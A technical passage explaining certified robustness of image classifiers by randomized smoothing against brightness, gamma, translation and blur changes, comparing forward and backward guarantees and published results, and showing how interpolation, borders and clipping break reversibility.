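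Putting this directly into the general theorem leads to expressions with no closed form, so Li and colleagues handle the change of width before the change of position. If A has a share p of the votes at x, its share p̃ after the change of width is at least

2Φ(e^k Φ⁻¹((1 + p)/2)) − 1 if k ≤ 0, and

2(1 − Φ(e^k Φ⁻¹(1 − p/2))) if k > 0.

Moving the cloud to (k, b) is then an ordinary Gaussian shift. With the rivals' share set to 1 − p̃, the prediction is safe if

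√((k/σ)² + (b/(e^(−k)τ))²) < Φ⁻¹(p̃).

The change of width weakens the guarantee much more when the attacker lowers the contrast than when they raise it. Suppose p is 99%. At k = 0.4 the cloud becomes narrower, and no region's probability can grow by more than a factor of e^0.4 = 1.49, so the 1% of dissenting votes can grow to at most 1.5%. At k = −0.4 the cloud becomes wider and more draws land far from the centre. If the dissenting votes lie there, they can grow to 8.4%.

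This makes the forward and the backward guarantee differ in size. Let σ = τ = 0.4 and suppose that the attacker uses k = 0.4 and b = 0.1. From the original, the certificate has to cover a rise in contrast. From the received picture, it has to cover the way back, which lowers the contrast and has the parameters −0.4 and −0.149. Putting these values into the condition gives the share of votes that class A needs:

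| Attack on the original | Needed at x for the forward guarantee | Needed at x′ for the backward guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0.4, b = 0.1 | 90.4% | 96.8% |
| k = −0.4, b = 0.1 | 96.6% | 89.8% |

A picture whose top class has 93% of the votes on both sides would therefore have only a forward guarantee against the first attack and only a backward guarantee against the second.

A certificate normally has to cover a range of attacks, such as |k| ≤ 0.4 and |b| ≤ 0.1. Li and colleagues do this by testing only the two corners (0.4, 0.1) and (−0.4, 0.1). They use a slightly stricter inequality, which replaces e^(−k) with the smaller of e^(−k) and 1. In the example, a picture passes if its top class has more than 96.8% of the votes.

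The stated range leaves out some inverses, such as (−0.4, −0.149), but the stricter inequality still covers them. For the inverse of an attack (k, b), the brightness term in the safety condition is e^k b divided by e^k τ, which equals b/τ. In the stricter inequality, this term is b/τ or larger. A received picture that satisfies the stricter inequality therefore has the same label as every possible original, so the defender needs no harder test for the backward guarantee.

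### Results on clean images

Li and colleagues tested the method in 2021 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They used 500 test images from each, 100,000 random copies per image and an error probability of 0.1%. The last column of the table shows the accuracy of an ordinary network when an attacker searched for the most damaging parameters. Before the attack, its accuracy was 98.6% on MNIST, 88.6% on CIFAR-10 and 74.4% on ImageNet.

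| Transformation | Dataset | Allowed range | Accuracy without attack, smoothed | Certified accuracy, smoothed | Ordinary network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | MNIST | 8 pixels | 99.6% | 99.6% | 0.0% |
| | CIFAR-10 | 20 pixels | 87.0% | 80.8% | 4.2% |
| | ImageNet | 100 pixels | 73.0% | 50.0% | 46.2% |
| Brightness | MNIST | ±50% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 96.6% |
| | CIFAR-10 | ±40% | 87.8% | 87.0% | 42.6% |
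| | ImageNet | ±40% | 72.2% | 70.0% | 18.4% |
| Brightness with contrast | MNIST | ±50% each | 98.0% | 97.6% | 93.2% |
| | CIFAR-10 | ±40% each | 86.8% | 82.4% | 9.6% |
| | ImageNet | ±40% each | 72.2% | 61.4% | 0.0% |

Smoothing over these parameters lowers ordinary accuracy by at most about two percentage points in the table. The gap between ordinary and certified accuracy depends mostly on how large the allowed range is compared with σ. For brightness on ImageNet, the range and σ are both 0.4, so certifying a picture requires just over 84% of its copies to agree. For translation, the range is 100 pixels and σ is 30, so the required radius is 3.3σ and 99.96% of the copies must agree. Certified accuracy is then 23 percentage points below ordinary accuracy.

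A larger σ can increase certified accuracy. With σ at 20 pixels, Li and colleagues certified nothing, because a radius of 100 pixels would be 5σ, which is beyond the sampling limit. When they raised σ to 40 pixels, certified accuracy rose to 55.4%, while ordinary accuracy dropped to 70.0%.

The certificates are sometimes conservative. For translation, the smoothed ImageNet classifier has a certified accuracy of 50.0%, but the strongest attack left 69.2% of the pictures correctly labelled, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. For brightness, the figures are 70.0% and 70.4%, so a better proof could raise the certified accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points.

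All these scores come from clean test images, and a defender who certifies received pictures may get fewer certificates. For brightness this need not be a serious problem, because 98% agreement is enough to give a picture a radius of 0.8 (2σ) before the attack, which leaves at least 0.4 afterwards. For translation, the largest radius that the defender can certify with σ = 30 is about 114 pixels. After a 100-pixel shift, the theorem guarantees no more than 14 pixels of that radius, while the backward guarantee requires 100. Some shifted pictures may still reach 100, but the clean scores don't guarantee that they will.

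Certifying each incoming image also takes time. On one modest GPU, certifying an ImageNet image took an average of 45 seconds for brightness, 162 seconds for translation and 326 seconds for brightness with contrast.

### Gamma correction

Gamma correction raises every pixel value to a power γ. With values between 0 and 1, a power above 1 darkens the image and a power below 1 brightens it, while black and white pixels stay the same. Applying γ and then β gives (x^γ)^β = x^(γβ), so the parameters multiply. A power of 1 leaves the image unchanged, and applying the power 1/γ reverses the correction.

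Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so a defender can draw log γ from a Gaussian distribution and use the theorem for additive parameters. If the standard deviation is 0.4 and p_A is 0.99, the certified powers run from 0.39 to 2.54. These limits are reciprocals, so the range contains the reciprocal of every power in it and both guarantees cover the same attacks.

Muravev and Petiushko (2021), in *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, draw the power itself from a Rayleigh distribution instead. This distribution has only positive values, and the probability of a value below z is F(z) = 1 − e^(−z²/(2s²)). They choose s ≈ 0.85, which puts the median at 1, so a random copy is equally likely to be brighter or darker than the input.

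If x′ = x^γ, a copy of x′ with the random power β is a copy of x with the power γβ. The attack therefore stretches the distribution by the factor γ instead of shifting it. For γ above 1, the worst classifier assigns A to all powers below some threshold, and the stretching pushes probability past that threshold. With p_B = 1 − p_A, A keeps more than half the votes for every γ between

γ₁ = √(ln p_A / ln ½) and γ₂ = √(ln(1 − p_A) / ln ½).

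Because these limits are not reciprocals of each other, a certificate computed on the original covers different attacks from one computed on the received picture x′. If the certificate at x′ covers powers from γ₁ to γ₂, one of them restores the original whenever the attacker's power lies between 1/γ₂ and 1/γ₁. With p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.2, Muravev and Petiushko obtain the interval from 0.71 to 1.33. A certificate with this interval covers attacks with powers from 0.71 to 1.33 if it is computed on the original, and from about 0.75 to 1.41 if it is computed on the received picture. An attack with power 1.4 is therefore covered only by the certificate on the received picture, and an attack with power 0.72 only by the certificate on the original.

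The difference grows with the classifier's confidence:

| p_A | p_B | Attacks covered when computed at the original | Attacks covered when computed at the received picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.71 to 1.33 | 0.75 to 1.41 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.57 to 1.52 | 0.66 to 1.76 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.39 to 1.82 | 0.55 to 2.56 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.12 to 2.58 | 0.39 to 8.3 |

In experiments on CIFAR-10, Rayleigh smoothing gave better certificates for small powers than Gaussian, Laplace or uniform smoothing of the logarithm. This helps against attackers who brighten a known original. If the guarantee is for a received picture, it helps against attackers who darkened it, because undoing a large power requires a small one. The choice of distribution should therefore depend on which guarantee the defender wants.

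Muravev and Petiushko also tried the reciprocal of a Rayleigh variable, which favours large powers, but the gain there was smaller than the original version's gain for small powers. They attribute this to the transformation itself. A power of 10 turns a mid-grey of 0.5 into 0.001, which is almost black, while a power of 0.1 turns it into 0.93, which is still some way from white. Large powers make different pictures look more alike, so the base classifier makes more mistakes on them.

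With ideal pixel values, they certified 81% of CIFAR-10 pictures with the correct label for powers from 0.154 to 2.44, and 63% of ImageNet pictures for powers from 0.100 to 2.68. The second interval is the widest that 1,000 random copies can certify at their error probability of 0.1%, so all 1,000 copies of each of those ImageNet pictures must have received the correct label.

Much of this robustness seems to come from training. Muravev and Petiushko tested a network that was trained on gamma-corrected pictures but used no smoothing, and it withstood almost the same range of powers as the smoothed one. Smoothing added a proof of robustness but required running the network many more times per picture.

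### A numerical method for other combinations

Each family so far has needed its own algebra. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) replaces most of it with a numerical procedure that works for any resolvable transformation and any smooth smoothing distribution. The method bounds how quickly the votes can change during an attack, rather than comparing the distributions at the beginning and end.

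Let h be the combined share of votes for the rival classes, and let the parameter β move gradually from the value that leaves the input unchanged to the attacker's chosen value. The method seeks a bound of the form v(h)w(β) on the rate at which h can grow. To find it, one draws many random parameters and calculates how strongly a small step in β would raise the probability density at each. The worst-case classifier assigns the draws with the highest values to the rival classes until these draws make up the share h. Adding up the values of these draws gives the bound.

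Dividing the bound by v(h) separates the two variables, and both sides can then be integrated:

ξ(h) = ∫ dh/v(h) and ĝ(β) = ∫ w along the path to β.

If the correct class has the share h_c at the starting picture, the label is safe along the whole path when

ĝ(β) < ξ(½) − ξ(1 − h_c).

The right-hand side measures how far the rivals are from half the votes, and the left-hand side measures how far the attack can move them toward it. For one additive parameter and Gaussian smoothing, ξ(h) is σΦ⁻¹(h) and ĝ(β) is |β|. The condition becomes |β| < σΦ⁻¹(h_c), which gives the same radius as Fischer and colleagues. In other cases the certified parameters need not form a ball or an ellipse.

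The method starts from the clean input. For a backward guarantee, the defender instead starts at x′ and tests the path to each inverse parameter. For example, in their gamma experiments, Korzh and colleagues separately certify powers from 0.5 to 1 and from 1 to 2, and each range consists of the inverses of the other. A received picture certified for powers from 0.5 to 1 is therefore safe against attackers who used powers from 1 to 2.

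The computation of ξ and ĝ takes place once for each network and transformation, and took 170 seconds for contrast with brightness. After that, each picture needs only the usual vote, here with 1,000 copies. On 500 ImageNet pictures, Korzh and colleagues report the following certified accuracies:

| Transformation | Allowed range | General Lipschitz | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±0.4 | 69% | 68% (Li and colleagues) |
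| Translation | ±56 pixels on each axis | 49% | 28% (Li and colleagues) |
| Contrast and brightness | factor 0.6 to 1.4, shift ±0.4 | 62% | 59% (Li and colleagues) |
| Gamma correction | power 1 to 2 | 66% | 54% (Muravev and Petiushko) |
| Gamma correction | power 0.5 to 1 | 66% | 61% (Muravev and Petiushko) |
| Brightness and translation | shift ±0.2, ±56 pixels on each axis | 46% | 2% (Li and colleagues) |

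These comparisons are hard to interpret. A difference of one to three points on 500 pictures could be due to chance. The gap for translation is too large for that, but it must come from something other than the theorem, such as the trained networks or the implementation, because the two methods have the same radius for Gaussian smoothing of an additive parameter. A combination that is not additive, such as contrast with brightness, is a better test of the method itself, and there the gain is small (85.5% against 83.4% on CIFAR-10).

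This is also a somewhat weaker kind of guarantee, because ξ and ĝ are themselves estimates. Korzh and colleagues find that a coarse grid of parameters overestimates both. Overestimating ĝ is safe, but overestimating ξ may not be. They report that the difference of ξ values in the condition stabilizes as the grid becomes finer. A strict error bound would take many more samples. They estimate about 38,000 to approximate one of the underlying distribution functions to within 0.01, and 3.8 million to within 0.001. The closed formulas for translation and brightness have only the sampling error of the vote.

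Combining several transformations can also make certified accuracy very low. With contrast factors from 0.8 to 1.2 and shifts of up to 25 pixels on each axis, it was 9%. When brightness was added, it fell to 6%, even with shifts limited to 15 pixels. Korzh and colleagues attribute this to excessive smoothing. The random copies differ so much from the photo that the correct class often gets less than half of the votes, and then no radius can be certified, however exact the calculation is.

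## Gaussian blur, which composes but cannot be undone

A brightness shift, a gamma correction or an ideal translation can be undone by another transformation of the same type. No Gaussian blur can undo another, but two in sequence are equivalent to one stronger blur, so comparing votes at x and x′ still works.

### Why blurs add

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. In a Gaussian blur, the weight at a distance of k pixels along one axis is

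G_α(k) = e^(−k²/(2α)) / √(2πα).

Li and colleagues call α the squared kernel radius. The radius, √α, is the standard deviation of the kernel's weights, measured in pixels. Setting α = 0 leaves the image unchanged, while α = 16 gives a radius of 4 pixels, a strong blur for a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide.

Blur is easiest to analyse by treating the picture as a sum of waves, some broad and some fine. A wave with a frequency of ω radians per pixel repeats every 2π/ω pixels. Blurring leaves each wave where it is and multiplies its height by e^(−αω²/2), so fine detail shrinks much faster than coarse shapes. A second blur of strength β multiplies the height by e^(−βω²/2), and the product of the two factors is e^(−(α+β)ω²/2). This is the factor for a single blur of strength α + β, and it holds at every frequency, so

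T(T(x, α), β) = T(x, α + β).

This is Lemma 1 of Li and colleagues, who prove it in the same way. The squared radii add, so blurring with a radius of 3 pixels and then 4 is equivalent to blurring once with a radius of 5, because 9 + 16 = 25.

Undoing a blur of strength 16 would take a blur of strength −16, which would have to enlarge every wave. A weighted average with positive weights cannot enlarge a wave. The family contains only strengths of zero or more, so any further blur raises the strength α.

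### Why sharpening fails in practice

A defender who knew α and had exact pixel values could still recover the original without using a blur. The factor e^(−αω²/2) is never zero, so the defender could divide each wave by it. But the division also enlarges every error in the received picture.

At α = 16 and a frequency of 1 radian per pixel, blurring divides the height of a wave by e⁸ ≈ 2,981. Stripes about six pixels apart whose brightness varies between 28 and 228 would then vary by only 0.034 of a brightness step either side of 128. An ordinary image file stores whole steps from 0 to 255, so every pixel becomes exactly 128. A photo of a plain grey card gives the same file, so no software can determine from the file which image was the original.

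Where some of the pattern survives, rounding errors hide it. If the rounding error contains a wave of this frequency with a height of 0.05 steps, dividing by the blur factor turns it into a wave of 149 steps, more than half the brightness range. A file with 16 bits per value would have much smaller errors, but the inverse would still fail at higher frequencies. At 2 radians per pixel, it multiplies errors by e³², or about 79 trillion.

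Deblurring software avoids such explosions by suppressing the finest waves or by filling in plausible detail. The result may look good, but it is a guess, and a backward guarantee has to cover the actual original. Losing fine detail can also be useful. Fischer and colleagues blur pictures when they train networks to withstand rotation, because interpolation errors consist largely of high frequencies, which the blur removes.

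### Certifying the received picture against more blur

Suppose the defender proves that a classifier's label stays the same when x′ is blurred further, by any strength β up to a limit B. Since x′ = T(x, α), the proof covers the pictures T(x, α + β), which are all at least as blurry as x′. The original x, which has blur strength 0, is not among them unless the attacker added no blur or x has no detail for blur to remove.

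Raising B, even without limit, adds only blurrier pictures to the certified region, so this kind of certificate never meets the covering condition for a picture that someone has actually blurred. With scaling, by contrast, a wider range of factors brought the original into the region.

### Votes that the two pictures share

A classifier g smoothed over blur strengths can do better, because it also blurs the original. Li and colleagues mainly draw the strengths from an exponential distribution with mean m, whose density at strength z is (1/m)e^(−z/m).

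A random copy of x′ with extra strength ε is also a copy of the original with total strength α + ε, so the total strength z describes every copy in both votes. It ranges from 0 upwards in the vote at x and from α upwards in the vote at x′. For z ≥ α, the density of z in the vote at x′ is e^(α/m) times its density in the vote at x.

For the forward guarantee, the defender knows the vote at x. Class A has the share p_A, and the rivals together have at most 1 − p_A. In the worst case, all the rivals' votes come from copies with z above α. Their share then grows by the factor e^(α/m), and A keeps its majority at x′ as long as e^(α/m)(1 − p_A) < ½. Solving for α gives the forward radius

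−m ln(2(1 − p_A)).

This agrees with the formula in the appendix of Li and colleagues, −m ln(1 − p_A + p_B), when p_B = 1 − p_A.

For the backward guarantee, the defender knows the vote at x′ instead. Li and colleagues apply their theorem to clean pictures, and the calculation that follows is not theirs. It uses the same theorem with the two distributions exchanged. In the vote at x, a copy has a strength of at least α with probability e^(−α/m). Among those copies, the strengths are distributed exactly as in the vote at x′, so A has the share p_A there. All the sharper copies might vote for a rival. A's share at x is therefore at least e^(−α/m)p_A, which is above one half if α is below the backward radius

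m ln(2p_A).

With m = 10 and p_A = 0.99, the forward radius is 39.1 and the backward radius is 6.8. If 99% of the copies of a received picture get the label "dog", then g keeps that label under any further blur of strength below 39.1. The original also had that label if the attacker's blur was weaker than 6.8. These limits correspond to kernel radii of about 6.3 and 2.6 pixels.

The theorem itself gives the same result. Let ξ(p) be its lower bound on a class's new share when the old share was p. With the distributions exchanged, ξ(p) = e^(−α/m)p, and when p_B = 1 − p_A, the safety condition ξ(p_A) + ξ(1 − p_B) > 1 reduces to α < m ln(2p_A). The printed theorem omits a condition used in its proofs, that the sets defining ξ(p) have probability at most p under the old distribution. Without that condition, every picture would get the backward radius m ln 2, no matter how divided its vote was.

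### Why the backward radius has a ceiling

The forward radius grows without limit as p_A approaches 1, although 100,000 random copies can certify at most about 89 when m = 10. The backward radius can never exceed m ln 2, or 6.9 for the same m, even if every copy of x′ gets the same label. In the forward direction, every blur strength in the vote at x′ also occurs in the vote at x, so the defender only has to allow for a change in how often it occurs. In the backward direction, part of the vote at x comes from pictures sharper than x′, which sampling from x′ cannot produce.

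Suppose the original x shows a zebra with narrow stripes. A blur of strength 10 removes the stripes, and f classifies the received picture x′ and all blurrier copies as "horse", but sharper copies as "zebra". With m = 10, the vote at x′ is unanimous for "horse". In the vote at x, 63% of the copies have a blur strength below 10, so g would have classified the original as "zebra", which cannot be inferred from the unanimous vote at x′.

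If a blur of strength 5 removes the stripes, only 39% of the copies in the vote at x are sharp enough to show them. g then labels the original "horse" too, and the backward guarantee holds even though the label is wrong and the defender has not recovered the stripes.

The ceiling m ln 2 is the median of the exponential distribution, and for every smoothing distribution over non-negative strengths, the backward radius cannot exceed the median. If at least half of the random strengths lie below α, at least half of the vote at x comes from copies sharper than x′. The classifier could give all of these copies labels other than A, leaving A without a majority at x whatever the defender observes at x′.

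A smoothed classifier can have a guarantee about the original even when the transformation is irreversible, because the defender needs only enough of the original's vote, not the original itself. The simple rule that irreversibility rules out any such guarantee applies to certificates that cover only further blurring. Here the covering condition still holds, since the exchanged calculation proves that g has the same label over a region that includes somewhat sharper pictures.

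### Uniform smoothing gives equal radii

The gap between the two radii depends on the smoothing distribution. Suppose the defender draws strengths uniformly from 0 to w. The total strength then lies between 0 and w in the vote at x, and between α and α + w in the vote at x′. The two distributions have the same density between α and w, where their ranges overlap. The remaining α/w of each distribution's probability lies outside the other's range.

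In the worst case, that whole share votes for A in the vote the defender knows and against A in the other. A is then left with p_A − α/w, which is above one half if

α < w(p_A − ½).

The argument is symmetric in x and x′, so the forward and backward radii are equal. The forward radius again matches the formula of Li and colleagues.

They also consider a folded Gaussian, which is the distribution of a normal variable's absolute value. The same exchange gives it a backward radius of σ(Φ⁻¹(¾) − Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A/2)), where σ is the standard deviation before folding. The table compares the three distributions when each has a standard deviation of 10.

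| Smoothing distribution | Forward radius, p_A = 0.80 | Backward radius, p_A = 0.80 | Forward radius, p_A = 0.99 | Backward radius, p_A = 0.99 | Ceiling on the backward radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 9.2 | 4.7 | 39.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Folded Gaussian | 10.1 | 7.0 | 31.5 | 11.0 | 11.2 |
| Uniform | 10.4 | 10.4 | 17.0 | 17.0 | 17.3 |

At 99% agreement, the exponential distribution has the largest forward radius and the smallest backward one. Li and colleagues found that it also had the largest average certified radius of the three distributions on clean pictures from all their datasets. But a defender who needs a guarantee about the unseen original has reason to prefer the uniform distribution.

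The table assumes that p_A is the same in every row, which may make the uniform distribution look better than it is. At this standard deviation, the uniform distribution's average strength is 17.3, compared with 10 for the exponential, so f has to classify blurrier copies. Setting w = 20 makes the average strengths equal, and the uniform distribution's backward radius at 99% agreement is then 9.8, still larger than the exponential's 6.8. Experiments would be needed to find out whether a trained network keeps the same level of agreement.

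### The attacker's blur has to be weak enough

The defender has to assume that the attacker's α is below the backward radius. The defender cannot confirm this from the vote, as the zebra example shows, and the image's softness is a poor clue because a photo of fog is soft even without tampering. If the assumption holds, the guarantee covers every possible original, whatever the exact value of α.

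For some pictures, the defender can check the assumed limit on α. When the original's pixel values lie between 0 and 255, a blur of strength α limits the difference between neighbouring pixels to 255/√(2πα), the contrast left at a perfectly sharp edge between black and white. At α = 6.8 this is 39 steps, and rounding can add at most one more. If two neighbouring pixels in x′ differ by more than 40 steps, the attacker's blur must have been weaker than 6.8. This check assumes that the attacker only blurred the picture, without sharpening it or adding noise afterwards. If no neighbouring pixels differ that much, the picture may still be untouched, but the limit on α remains an assumption.

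A weak attack does little to prevent the defender from certifying x′. Suppose other classes receive 1% of the vote at the original input, and the attacker uses a blur of strength 5. With exponential smoothing and m = 10, their share can rise to at most 1.6%, so the backward radius at x′ is still about 6.8, which is enough to cover the attack. With translation, by contrast, the attacker's shift can reduce the certified radius by the full length of the shift.

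If the attacker also shifts the picture, the two effects multiply. With an exponential distribution for the blur and a Gaussian one for the shift, A's share at the original is at least

e^(−α/m) Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖a‖/σ),

where a is the shift and σ is the standard deviation of the random shifts. For p_A = 0.99, m = 10 and σ = 30 pixels, a blur of strength 3 together with a shift of 20 pixels leaves at least 70% of the votes for A. A larger p_A can compensate for a longer shift, but the median still limits the blur.

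### Certified accuracy against blur

Li and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to certify classifiers against Gaussian blur. They used exponential smoothing and the same 500 test images per dataset as for brightness and translation. The certified accuracies below are forward guarantees, computed on clean images. The last column follows from the backward calculation.

| Dataset | Allowed α | Mean strength m | Certified accuracy, forward | Smoothed classifier under attack | Ordinary network under attack | Ceiling on the backward radius |
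|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | up to 36 | 10 | 90.6% | 91.2% | 12.2% | 6.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | up to 16 | 5 | 63.6% | 65.8% | 3.4% | 3.5 |
| ImageNet | up to 36 | 10 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% | 6.9 |

The forward certificates are close to the best possible for these classifiers. On ImageNet, accuracy under the strongest attack was only one percentage point higher than the certified accuracy.

The scores do not apply to a defender who must certify a received picture against the same range of blurs. On MNIST and ImageNet, a forward certificate for strengths up to 36 requires 98.6% of the votes. The same share of votes on a received picture gives a backward radius of 6.8, and no share could raise it to 36 with this smoothing distribution.

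A larger mean would raise the ceiling, but at a cost in accuracy. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues tried three values of m, each for both training and smoothing:

| Mean strength m | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy for α up to 36, forward | Ceiling on the backward radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.4% | 0.0% | 3.5 |
| 10 | 59.2% | 51.6% | 6.9 |
| 20 | 53.2% | 48.4% | 13.9 |

A backward guarantee for strengths up to 36 would need an exponential distribution with a mean above 52, or a uniform one that extends beyond 72. More than half of the random copies would then be blurrier than the strongest attack, so accuracy would probably fall well below 53%.

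The failure at m = 5 probably comes from training. At that setting, certifying a strength of 36 requires 99.96% of the votes. If f labels copies correctly only up to some strength, that strength must be at least 39.5 to win that many votes. Only about one training picture in 2,700 would have been that blurry, so the network had little chance to learn from them.

Combining blur with other changes lowers certified accuracy further. On ImageNet, it was 32.8% for blurs up to strength 10 combined with shifts up to 10 pixels and brightness and contrast changes up to 20%. The mean blur strength in that test was 5, so a backward guarantee could cover only blurs up to strength 3.5.

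### Other kinds of blur

*GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) reports slightly higher forward scores for Gaussian blur, with 91.0% on MNIST and 67.4% on CIFAR-10. Its MNIST limit of 6 appears to be the same as Li and colleagues' 36, but expressed as an unsquared radius.

Their theory section groups Gaussian blur with translation and applies the radius formula for Gaussian smoothing to both. Taken literally, the formula would require the defender to draw negative blur strengths half the time.

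Hao and colleagues also certify blurs that do not compose, such as the blur from an out-of-focus lens or from a camera that zooms during the exposure. They train a second neural network to imitate the blur. One part of this network encodes the picture, another encodes the blur's parameters, and the network adds the two codes before it produces the blurred picture. The defender randomizes the parameters and also adds noise to the sum of the codes to account for how the real blur departs from simple addition. The certified radius shrinks further in proportion to the imitation error.

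On CIFAR-10, this gave certified accuracies of 25.0% for defocus blur, 44.6% for zoom blur and 39.7% for rotational blur, each over a range chosen for that blur. These are again forward guarantees. The backward calculation for Gaussian blur does not extend directly to these families, because blurring x′ again gives an image that could not have been made by blurring the original once.

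## How interpolation, rounding, clipping and image borders break reversibility

Rotating a plane by 15 degrees is reversible, because rotating it back returns every point to where it started. But a classifier receives a digital image, which is a fixed grid of pixels with a limited set of values, and software has to fit the result back into that grid after each transformation. This step can turn two different images into the same one, and then the defender cannot recover the original even if they know the exact angle.

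### Interpolation

To rotate a picture, software goes through the pixels of the new picture and works out where each one came from in the old picture. That position usually falls between pixels. *Bilinear interpolation* computes a value for it from the four surrounding pixels. If the position lies a fraction s of the way from the left column to the right one and a fraction t of the way from the upper row to the lower one, the new value is

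(1 − s)(1 − t)p₀₀ + s(1 − t)p₁₀ + (1 − s)t p₀₁ + st p₁₁,

where p₀₀ and p₁₀ are the upper left and upper right pixels, and p₀₁ and p₁₁ are the ones below them. A position exactly on a pixel takes that pixel's value, and a position in the middle of the four takes their average.

Averaging can destroy detail completely. Suppose a picture has vertical stripes one pixel wide that alternate between 0 and 200. Shifting it sideways by half a pixel averages neighbouring stripes into an even grey of 100. A plain grey picture would give the same result, so, as after a strong blur, the original can't be recovered from the shifted picture alone.

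Even where some detail survives, repeated interpolation changes it. In a black picture with a single white pixel, of value 255, at the centre of rotation, one turn of 30 degrees gives each of the pixel's four nearest neighbours a value of 17, while two turns of 15 degrees give them 11. Li and colleagues show the same effect on a photograph. In the black picture, if the second turn goes back by 15 degrees, it smears the white pixel again, and the neighbours also end up at 11, although they started at 0.

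Fischer and colleagues define the *interpolation error* as the difference between transforming a picture twice and transforming it once with the combined parameter:

ε(a, b, x) = T(T(x, a), b) − T(x, a + b).

Suppose an attacker turns a picture x by an angle a to produce x′, and the defender then turns x′ by a random angle b. For an ideal picture, the result is the same as turning x once by a + b. On a pixel grid, the two results differ by an amount that depends on the picture, a and b. A randomly turned copy of x′ is therefore no longer a copy of x turned by some other angle, so the votes at x′ no longer count as votes at x.

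Ignoring interpolation error removes the proof, but the classifier may still work well. Fischer and colleagues ignored it when they smoothed ordinary networks over rotation angles. Accuracy against an attacker who picks the worst of 100 random angles rose from 26% to 85% on CIFAR-10 and from 56% to 76% on ImageNet. Fischer and colleagues class this as a heuristic defence. A certificate also needs a bound on the error, either for a known original image or for every possible original.

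Rescaling causes larger errors. Muravev and Petiushko scaled pictures and then returned them to their original size, which visibly blurred them. On CIFAR-10, adding enough noise to cover the average error would have reduced accuracy too much, and the same was true on ImageNet. Shrinking is harder to handle than enlarging. A picture at half its width and height has only a quarter as many pixels, so it cannot hold all the original values, while an enlarged picture can.

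### Image borders

Shifting an image by whole pixels needs no interpolation, but it pushes some pixels out of the frame and leaves a gap on the opposite side that must be filled. The table shows what happens to the row [1, 2, 3, 4] when it is shifted one place to the right and then one place back.

| What fills the gap | After the shift to the right | After the shift back |
|---|---|---|
| The pixels that left on the other side (wrap-around) | [4, 1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3, 4] |
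| Black | [0, 1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3, 0] |
| A mirror image of the pixels next to the edge (reflection) | [2, 1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3, 2] |

A shifted row can be restored only if the border wraps around. With black padding, the received row [0, 1, 2, 3] could have come from [1, 2, 3, v] for any value v. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 rows and three colour channels, so a sideways shift by one pixel removes 96 values. A backward guarantee then has to hold for all of the roughly 10²³¹ possible originals.

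Li and colleagues define translation with reflection padding and call it additive, although they note that translation with black padding is not. If reflection-padded translation were additive, shifting the row by +1 and then by −1 would leave it unchanged, but its last value changes from 4 to 2. The claim is true for wrap-around shifts, and would be true if the software kept the parts of the picture that leave the frame.

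Border effects matter even when the original image is known, because the smoothing proof combines the attacker's shift and the random shift into a single shift. With reflection padding as Li and colleagues define it, that step fails near the border. A shift of 100 pixels replaces 45% of the columns in a 224-pixel-wide image. Unless their software treated the border differently, their smoothing certificates for translation lack a complete proof. Their exhaustive search avoids this problem because it never combines two shifts.

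Rotation pushes the corners of a picture out of the frame. Fischer and colleagues reduce the resulting error by blacking out everything outside a circle before classification. The contents of the circle stay in the frame at every angle. This is consistent with the theory as long as the classifier treats all pictures in the same way, but it removes at least 21% of the area of a square picture.

Several groups have built networks whose output provably stays the same under every wrap-around shift. That guarantee does not cover a slight turn of the camera, which moves part of the scene out of the picture at one edge and brings new content in at the other. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, imitated this movement by cropping 224-pixel squares from different positions in 256-pixel ImageNet pictures. They tested AFC, a network with exact wrap-around invariance, against an attacker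 who chooses the most damaging shift.

A one-pixel shift changed AFC's class label for 2.7% of the pictures. In a stricter test, Shifman and Weiss used the network's internal representation to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class. The match changed for 10% of the pictures after a one-pixel shift and for 45% when the attacker could shift by up to nine pixels. For DINOv2, a large model without built-in invariance, a one-pixel shift changed the label for 6.6% of the pictures and the match for 38%. Exact invariance to wrap-around shifts therefore seems to help with realistic shifts, but the proof does not cover them.

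Shifman and Weiss also propose a remedy that works with any classifier. It scores each smaller square in the picture using only that square's pixels, then classifies the square with the highest score. A wrap-around shift leaves the same squares available, so the choice and the label stay the same. After a realistic shift, the choice changes only if a square at the edge has the highest score before or after the shift. With DINOv2, this reduced label changes under a one-pixel shift from 6.6% to 1.3%, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%. But it doesn't give a backward guarantee for a single photo, because the strip that left the frame may have been part of a higher-scoring square.

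### Clipping

Pixel values in a file have a minimum and a maximum. If the maximum is 1.0, brightening a pixel of value 0.9 by 0.2 gives 1.0 instead of 1.1. Darkening it by 0.2 then gives 0.8, not the original 0.9. In an 8-bit file, the same change adds 51 to each value, so all 52 values from 204 to 255 become 255.

Unlike interpolation, clipping visibly marks the pixels that may have lost information. A defender who knows the brightness shift can restore every pixel still below the maximum, so only the fully white pixels are uncertain. Brightening may therefore remove nothing from a picture of a dark room but most of the detail from a photo of a snowfield.

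Published certificates for brightness and contrast generally do not account for clipping. Muravev and Petiushko point out that earlier work usually feeds the transformed values straight into the network, without rounding or clipping them. The 70% certified accuracy that Li and colleagues report for brightness on ImageNet therefore does not necessarily apply to images that an attacker has brightened and saved in an ordinary image file.

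If the attacker can only brighten, clipping makes brightness behave like blur, in that changes add up but cannot be undone. For example, adding 0.1 twice and clipping each time gives the same result as adding 0.2 and clipping once. A defender could smooth over random amounts of brightening, as with blur strengths, and get a backward guarantee with the same ceiling. This follows from the additive rule, though nobody seems to have tested it.

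### Eight-bit storage

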